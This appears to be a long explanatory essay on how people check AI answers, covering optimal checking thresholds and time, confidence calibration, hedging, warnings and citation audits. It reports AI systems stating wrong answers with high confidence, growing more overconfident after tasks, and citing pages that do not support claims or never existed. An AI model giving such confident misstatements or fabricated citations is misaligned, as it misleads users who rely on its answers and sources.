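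It can be sensible to object less readily when a machine is usually right. Suppose a reader rates how suspicious each answer looks. Her ratings average 0 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, so her sensitivity (d') is 2. A rating of x is then exp(2x − 2) times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one. By Peh and colleagues' rule, if missing an error and objecting to a correct answer are equally harmful, she should object only when this ratio exceeds the odds that an answer is correct. Her best threshold is therefore a rating of 1 + ln(odds)/2.

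| Share of answers that are wrong | Best threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 7.9 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 5.4 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 68% | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.9 |

The reader's skill is the same in every row. When the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 5%, her miss rate rises from 16% to 68%, but escaped errors fall from 8% of all answers to 3.4%. A high miss rate, or what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, can therefore occur even when the work is better overall. The 54% miss rate in the second row is close to the students' 51.1%, but there is no evidence that their d' was 2, so the match may be a coincidence.

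The weak point of this defence is its assumption that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If a miss does 19 times as much harm, the best threshold for a model that is wrong 5% of the time goes back to 1, and the miss rate goes back to 16%. The reader would then needlessly flag about 15 of every 100 answers. Someone who gets used to a model on easy questions and keeps the same threshold for serious ones will miss far too many errors.

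### How long is it worth checking?

The reader in this example gives every answer the same attention, but people can also decide how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out the best checking time for someone who counts both the minutes spent checking and the minutes later lost to missed mistakes. The mathematics comes from B. O. Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy and his later papers on how best to distribute a search effort.

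Suppose a model's draft contains an error with probability q, and the user checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, she needs k minutes on average to find it. She searches steadily and doesn't know where the error is, so each minute has the same chance of success, and she finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − exp(−V/k). With k = 5, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. An error she finds takes R minutes to repair, and one she misses adds c minutes of work later.

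The expected total, leaving out the time to write the request and wait for the draft, is

V + q × [(1 − exp(−V/k)) × R + exp(−V/k) × c].

She should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute. The probability that the draft contains an error she hasn't found yet is q × exp(−V/k). In the next minute she finds it with about 1/k of that probability, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The saving drops to exactly one minute when

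q × exp(−V/k) = k/(c − R).

Lijo's calculation depends on the quantity on the right, called q* here. Solving for V gives the best checking time, k ln(q/q*). If the model's error rate, q, is below q*, checking isn't worth the time.

In Lijo's example, k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so a missed error wastes ten hours and q* = 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escaped errors (share of drafts) |
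|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 3% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

The last column hardly changes because the user stops checking when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, whichever model she uses. With a worse model, that chance starts higher, so she checks for longer. Replacing a model that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time saves her eight minutes per draft, but about as many errors escape. In the earlier example, fewer errors escaped as the model improved because the reader's d' stayed the same. Here, the user checks less when the model is better, so she finds a smaller share of its errors.

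If a link to the right page makes errors easier to find, cutting k from 5 minutes to 2.5, q* falls by half to 0.42%. Escaped errors also fall by half, as long as the user was already checking. Her best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 with a model that is wrong 10% of the time, but rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 with one that is wrong 1% of the time, because a proper check now takes little enough time to be worthwhile.

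The calculation also shows how much time a user loses by trusting a model too much. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and the user believes it is wrong 1% of the time. She checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5% of her drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. She saves about 12.3 minutes per draft on checking and repairs but later loses 45.8 minutes to the extra errors, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. In general, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft.

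This formula holds only if the user still does some checking. When she overtrusts the model tenfold, that requires an error rate above 8.5%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, the same overtrust makes her skip checking altogether, which adds only 2.5 minutes per draft. Distrusting a model tenfold adds 7 minutes, about a fifth of the 33.5, so a user who isn't sure how good a model is should lean towards checking too much.

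### Do people check like this?

Lijo's calculation assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that fixing it introduces no new ones. It also assumes that the chance of finding the error follows the exponential curve, and that the user decides beforehand how long to check, trying to minimize her expected minutes given what she believes about the model. Some of the results depend heavily on these assumptions.

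If errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm, and escaped errors no longer stay constant. If the user stops as soon as she finds one error, the escape rate is 0.60% when the model is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better model. A search can also have a definite end. The café owner has one date to check and is finished once she finds the right line on the right page. The finding about overtrust is much more robust. Whatever the curve, someone who overrates the model spends no more time checking than she should and lets through at least as many errors as she would if she judged it accurately.

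The least realistic assumption is probably that users count all the time lost to a mistake, since it is often someone else's time. If the user in the example counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, q* rises from 0.85% to 10%, and she won't check a model that is wrong one time in ten. This might help explain why the pilots who felt accountable checked more.

Some experiments suggest that people do decide whether to check in roughly this way. Lijo cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people also resisted more wrong answers when money depended on their answers and they learned their results.

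Lijo also discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, which had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, was right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Overtrust would explain why people with GPT-4 were faster and less accurate, but so would low stakes. Consultants who knew how unreliable GPT-4 was might still have checked little if a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell people the error rate.

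The behavior of Skitka's students is hard to explain by their beliefs alone. They thought the computer was less reliable than it was, so by Lijo's reasoning they should have checked too much. Limited attention could explain why they didn't, because looking at the gauges took time away from steering. Low stakes could also explain it, since the students were taking part for course credit.

Lijo tested two of the predictions, but on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each line in company filings. Its instructions stated the cost of a lookup and of a missed error. When told the true error rate, it checked more when errors were more common, but 96% of its reviews covered either every line or none, whereas Lijo's formula predicts a gradual increase. In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that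 only 3% did. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. This is weak evidence about human users, because they have to judge the stakes and the error rate themselves.

### Learning how often a model is wrong

Both calculations assume that the user knows the model's error rate, which is hard to learn from experience. After a few weeks of good answers, a user can feel sure that the model is reliable long before she has enough evidence. Someone who has checked 30 answers and found them all correct can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that it is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, she would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error, all on the same kind of task.

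*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond to errors they have seen. In the study, 577 US adults saw an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and won 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

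People relied less on a tool that failed more often, but the adjustment was modest. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had some reason to expect different results, however, because they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams. The bids also measure willingness to use a tool rather than how closely people check its work.

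Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference too small to be reliable. The bids therefore give no clear evidence that easy failures counted for more. This matters because models sometimes fail at things people find easy, and a user who saw such a failure might be expected to stop judging a model's reliability by the difficulty of the question.

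Participants in that experiment saw every failure, along with a summary of the tool's results. Ordinary users learn only from the errors they find out about, so each missed error makes the model look better than it is. The reader with a d' of 2, using a model that is wrong 5% of the time, catches 1.6 of the 5 errors in every 100 answers. If she never hears about the rest, she may conclude that the model is wrong only 1.6% of the time and raise her threshold to match. She will then miss 86% of its errors and catch fewer than one error per 100 answers, so the model will seem even more reliable than she thought.

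## Does confident or friendly wording hide mistakes?

Users who rarely find out about a model's errors have to judge its answers partly by how they sound. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" help users spot mistakes if the model uses them mostly in wrong answers. But users can be misled if the model states guesses as confidently as facts, or if its friendly tone makes them trust whatever it says.

People rely more on answers that are worded confidently. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants chose whether to rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's".

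### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states its confidence in each as a percentage. To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of that bin's answers that were right.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
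| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|.

Here, the stated confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.11).

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the percentages help anyone find the errors. A second model could also get 74 of the 100 answers right but give its confidence as 74% every time. Its ECE would be zero, but the percentages wouldn't help its user tell which 26 answers are wrong.

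The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first model scores 0.68 and the second 0.5, although the second is better calibrated. AUC is closely related to sensitivity (d'). If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, d' is √2 × z(AUC), or about 0.7 for the first model.

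*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of why ranking matters. A model with a well-calibrated confidence score gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by withholding the least certain answers, its developer would also have to withhold more than half of the right answers.

### How well do current models state their confidence?

Newer models tend to be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), expected calibration error (lower is better) fell from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. There are exceptions, such as the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than all of these models.

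Models' stated confidence has improved less at ranking right answers above wrong ones than at matching their actual accuracy. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports three sets of results for the same models. In the first set, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 and an AUC of 0.85. In the last, its ECE was 0.075 and its AUC was 0.67. An ECE of 0.075 is still respectable, but an AUC of 0.67 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence about a third of the time.

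*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers 90 or higher. In one test condition, 123 answers in that range averaged 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. When the evidence was harder to find, the models gave 167 wrong answers in total. They rated 72% of these at about 80 or higher and only 9% below 50.

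The 72% figure doesn't by itself prove poor calibration. A model that gave 90% confidence to every answer and was right 90% of the time would be well calibrated. But all its mistakes would also come with 90% confidence, so its stated confidence wouldn't help users detect them.

Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots revise their confidence after doing a task. In the study, which Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and four chatbots predicted their scores on trivia, American football results, the Academy Awards and a game of identifying sketches, then estimated afterwards how they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average,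 and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

Cash collected the data over two years, so many of the models are old, and Gemini's sketch results are an extreme case. An estimated total is also different from a confidence rating for each answer. Still, the study is a reason for the café owner not to be very reassured if she asks "Are you sure?" and the model says yes. Cash thinks the question is worth asking anyway, because if the model says its confidence is low, that is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

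### What readers infer from an explanation

Most users see an explanation instead of a percentage. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a model's uncertainty such explanations convey. A language model assigns a probability to each word or symbol it might write next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers defined the model's confidence as the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to the letter it chose. For short trivia questions, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true". Users don't normally see these probabilities.

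The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. In two experiments, 301 people in the US read such explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. The second varied the wording, and its results are in the last column of the table.

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
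|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC of about 0.6 corresponds to a d' of 0.3 or 0.4, compared with about 1 for the models' internal confidence. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the text left out. When readers misjudged the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, they usually overestimated it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

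The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. Readers would probably look less overconfident on everyday questions, where models are right more often. The choice of questions matters less for the AUC, which doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong.

In the second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Both are near chance, partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

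To see what would happen if the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where it happened to do so. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the internal confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Readers' estimates were then closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the last column shows.

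No reader used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data they used to evaluate the method, which overstates its benefit. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the ECE 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations.

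Matched wording helped people judge the model better but didn't make their own answers more accurate, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone in the café owner's position can do more with a doubt, since she can look at the notice or call the tax office.

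### Adding "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some of these people, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

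People who saw no hedges in the AI's answers got 64% of the questions right, compared with 73% for those who saw first-person hedges and 68% for those who saw impersonal ones. Only the improvement from first-person hedges was statistically reliable. People without the AI did best, at 74%, but the AI in this comparison was wrong half the time.

The results look different when split by whether the AI was right:

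| Answers shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-hedge group | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.9 |

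The last column counts rejecting the AI's answer as a flag. In the first-person group, people who saw a hedge rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, and their sensitivity was the same. In the impersonal group, sensitivity was somewhat lower with a hedge. These results are what we'd expect from randomly placed hedges, which can make people warier but can't show them which answers are wrong.

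Yet the first-person group did better than the no-hedge group even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps an occasional "I'm not sure" reminded people that the system was fallible and led them to check its other answers. People in the first-person group searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, but overall they did not search reliably more often than the no-hedge group. The split by right and wrong answers was also exploratory, and d' values calculated from its averages are rough.

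First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again, which is a drawback for the developer. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. In studies of cognitive forcing, people were also least keen on the version that helped them most.

### Labels, percentages and highlights

A developer can also show doubt outside the text of the answer, for example by adding a label or highlighting uncertain words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they checked an answer.

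In the main experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer. As in Kim and colleagues' study, the confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

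People rated answers labelled high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the labels raised or lowered trust without helping people detect mistakes. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a low-confidence label affected people's judgement about as much as a real error did.

If the label had always been correct and the two effects had added together, the gap between right and wrong answers would have doubled to 0.3 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. That would be a small improvement for a label that was never wrong. People might take a chatbot's labels more seriously after using it for weeks and finding them reliable, which they can't learn from one screenshot.

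Users would also have to agree on what a confidence label means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the answer had already been checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads 85% this way will check less than the number warrants.

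More detailed signals can have a similar effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words, marking it on relations within the answer, and giving a single rating for the whole answer. The word-level marks increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors. The relation-level marks led people to click fewer links and search the web less. People apparently treated the marks as a substitute for outside evidence, so even accurate marks could leave them with fewer chances to catch unmarked mistakes.

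### Friendly chatbots

A chatbot can also gain trust by being conversational, without claiming to be certain. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, mentions the false claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

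People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally hold a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. A chatty style makes that rule less likely to come to mind, so people lose some useful suspicion.

The experiment also varied the help people got with checking. One group got no help, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The other two groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported the claim, which was optional for one group and compulsory for the other. The icon alone did not lower trust, but people who clicked the button found the information less credible. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so comparing them with people who didn't click could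 exaggerate the benefit.

Because the assistant was always wrong, the study can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The style might raise trust in correct answers just as much. People would then still accept more errors, but only because they trusted all answers more, and a stricter threshold for accepting answers would fix that.

Other evidence suggests that a chatbot's manner is not always harmful. In a 2025 experiment by Pak and colleagues, a chatbot mixed invented answers with correct ones during a difficult quiz, and politeness made people less susceptible to the invented ones. In another experiment, where people could check a warm chatbot's answers on the web, warmth had only an indirect effect on overreliance. Developers therefore have more reason to test a particular style than to make every chatbot curt.

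### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a general warning below the conversation. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students, who chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answers. They switched 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one.

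This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title implies. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the students had no clear error to catch. Students in both groups took little of the advice, so the warning could have had little effect. The results are also consistent with the warning halving or doubling the odds that a student would switch.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people respond to chatbot errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they reviewed, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied an answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at choosing when to rely on the model. In another, by Spearing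 and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

A general warning does little because it appears with both right and wrong answers, as the "Verify" label did for the students in Skitka's study. It can at most make users more willing to object, which helps if they overestimate the model.

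Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. A notice that a chatbot often confuses the time limits for different tax procedures would give the café owner a reason to check the 60-day figure specifically.

### When hedging is informative

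Expressed doubt may make people more careful, but it helps them find errors only if the model expresses it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Hedging every answer would just add another general warning.

How much this could help depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model hedges its least certain answers, including 10% of the right ones. The last two rows of the table use the lowest and highest AUC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Confidence Comes from Experience* and assume the normal curves described earlier.

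| Hedging policy | Answers hedged | Errors among them | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 | 10 | 10% | none left |
| A random tenth | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Least certain answers, AUC 0.67 | 12 | 2.5 | 22% | 8% |
| Least certain answers, AUC 0.85 | 15 | 5.7 | 39% | 5% |

A user with time to check 15 answers would come across 1.5 errors on average if she picked them at random, but 5.7 if she checked the ones that the better-ranking model hedged. Hedging also lets the model give correct answers that it would withhold if it refused whenever it was unsure. Developers might improve the ranking further by rewarding well-calibrated confidence in training.

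Users may wrongly treat an answer without a hedge as safe. Suppose someone used to check 30 answers at random, which would find 3 of the 10 errors. Now she checks only the hedged answers. With the better ranking, she finds nearly twice as many errors in half the checks, but with the worse one she finds 2.5, slightly fewer than before. Even with the better ranking, 5% of the unhedged answers are wrong, about six times the 0.85% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in Lijo's example. The café owner should look up her deadline whether or not the model sounds sure of it.

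## Do citations help users find errors?

A link under the café owner's answer would save her from searching for the right page herself. She would find the mistake only if she opened the link and the page covered her case. A link could also make her less careful, because an answer with sources looks as if someone has already checked it.

### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well an answer cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements whose citations fully support them. Nearly every sentence about the outside world counts as a statement, even an obvious one. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

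Suppose the café owner's model replies in five sentences with six citations:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Content of the pages | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. You can object if you think the assessment is too high. | A | A has this rule | Yes |
| 2. You have 60 days from the date of the notice. | B | B gives 30 days | No |
| 3. You must object in writing and give your reasons. | A, C | A covers writing, C covers reasons | Yes, together |
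| 4. You still have to pay the tax in the meantime. | None | | No |
| 5. You can send the objection online or by post. | C, D | C has this rule, D is about registering a company | Yes, by C |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count as supporting, so precision is 67%. Both citations in sentence 3 count because the two pages together fully support the sentence, but neither does alone.

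Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. Sentence 4 may be true even though it has no source, and a sentence that matches its source can still be false because the source is wrong. Precision also treats the citations to B and D as equally bad, although opening B shows the café owner the mistake and opening D only wastes her time.

Some newer evaluations separate these cases. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) evaluates deep-research tools, which search many web pages and write a long report. The paper uses a language model to label each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. It then reports the percentage of claims with a link that are supported (75% in the café owner's example) and the percentage of all claims that are supported (60%).

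In 2023, Liu and colleagues had human reviewers score four AI search engines' answers to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied closely from web pages, since copied sentences nearly always match their source but may not answer the question.

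### Recent audits

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports an audit in 14 languages by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists judged whether the sources supported the claims. They also counted it as a sourcing problem if an assistant gave no source or credited a claim to an organization in a way that nobody could verify.

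The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers overall, with rates of 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the three assistants other than Gemini was 18%. Gemini gave no link to specific content in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as naming a broadcaster without linking to it. The journalists may have encouraged this by asking each assistant to use the journalist's own broadcaster as a source where possible.

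These figures count whole answers, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 figures for sentences and citations. The journalists' comments give a better idea of what users would encounter. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Some links led to a broadcaster's front page, and others to pages that had never existed.

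Between an earlier BBC study and the EBU (2025) round, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a 2026 round, so its figures describe assistants from about 18 months ago.

The 2026 audits mostly cover deep-research tools. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked reports from 14 models for whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on whether the page supported the claim. When the tools searched more, that score fell, while the other two stayed about the same. A user who only glances at a link will usually see a real page on the right topic, which doesn't tell her whether the claim is correct.

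*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of financial reports, found that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report said the UK's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but it linked to the authority's own page, where the timetable gives 3 November. Much as in the café owner's case, a reader who opened the link could have caught the error. Another report gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys but linked to a page that had never existed. A reader who tried that link might have rejected a true claim.

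Citation scores depend heavily on what a benchmark measures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks. One tests whether the cited page supports the claim, and accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The other uses tasks from real Perplexity users, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so the gap doesn't mean that one group of tools is worse.

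*DEER* (2025) points out that existing citation checkers typically test only sentences with a citation, so they would skip the café owner's fourth sentence. A tool could improve its score on such a test by citing only its safest claims. DEER's method looks elsewhere in the report for sources that might support an uncited claim.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces how some citations go wrong inside a deep-research tool, where several models may gather notes while another, the orchestrator, writes the report. One orchestrator paraphrased a note based on Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation. In another case, the notes and the report cited different World Bank documents for the same information. Someone checking that report could search the wrong document and conclude that a correct claim had no basis.

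### Links in everyday conversations

Audits of search tools cover answers that usually come with sources, but links seem to be much rarer in ordinary conversations. In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, only 1.33% of answers contained a written web address, or 1.46% when formatted links and sources that the platforms had saved separately are included.

Answers invoked an authority far more often than they gave a web address, and the two were barely correlated (0.03). By a rough calculation from the study's figures, 1.8% of answers that invoked an authority contained a web address, compared with 1.1% of the others.

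Users who visibly questioned an answer either checked it, by asking for evidence or confirmation, or challenged it, by disputing it or offering a correction. This behaviour was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users in the top tenth questioned more than 70% of answers, compared with 28.7% overall.

Users more often questioned answers that included a web address, both to check them and to challenge them. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.73 times as high as for other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.86 times as high. The links may have given users something to object to, or models may have supplied links mainly when the subject was already in dispute, but it's impossible to tell which from the transcripts.

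Hedging was the only feature reliably associated with a shift towards checking rather than challenging, and the shift was small. When an answer contained a hedge, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. The shift was larger in conversations about technical help, where checks were up 8% and challenges were down 14%. Hedges might prompt people to ask for evidence, but users may also ask more questions about the kinds of problem on which models hedge.

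Users probably saw more links than these figures suggest, because about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite a source had no surviving link or source in the exported Perplexity records. The records also don't include clicks, so if a user opened a link, found that the answer was right and carried on, Biswas and Lin's classifier would count that as accepting the answer without a check. It's also unclear from the study how many checks and challenges the classifier missed, or whether a second human reviewer would have separated checks from challenges in the same way.

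### Trusting citations without reading them

Researchers have to vary citations at random to find out whether they raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Some of those shown citations got links from a web search for the answer, while the rest got links taken at random from other participants' questions.

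Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The citations appeared as numbers such as [1], and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over the number. They did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, so most of the small increase in trust must have come from the citation numbers themselves.

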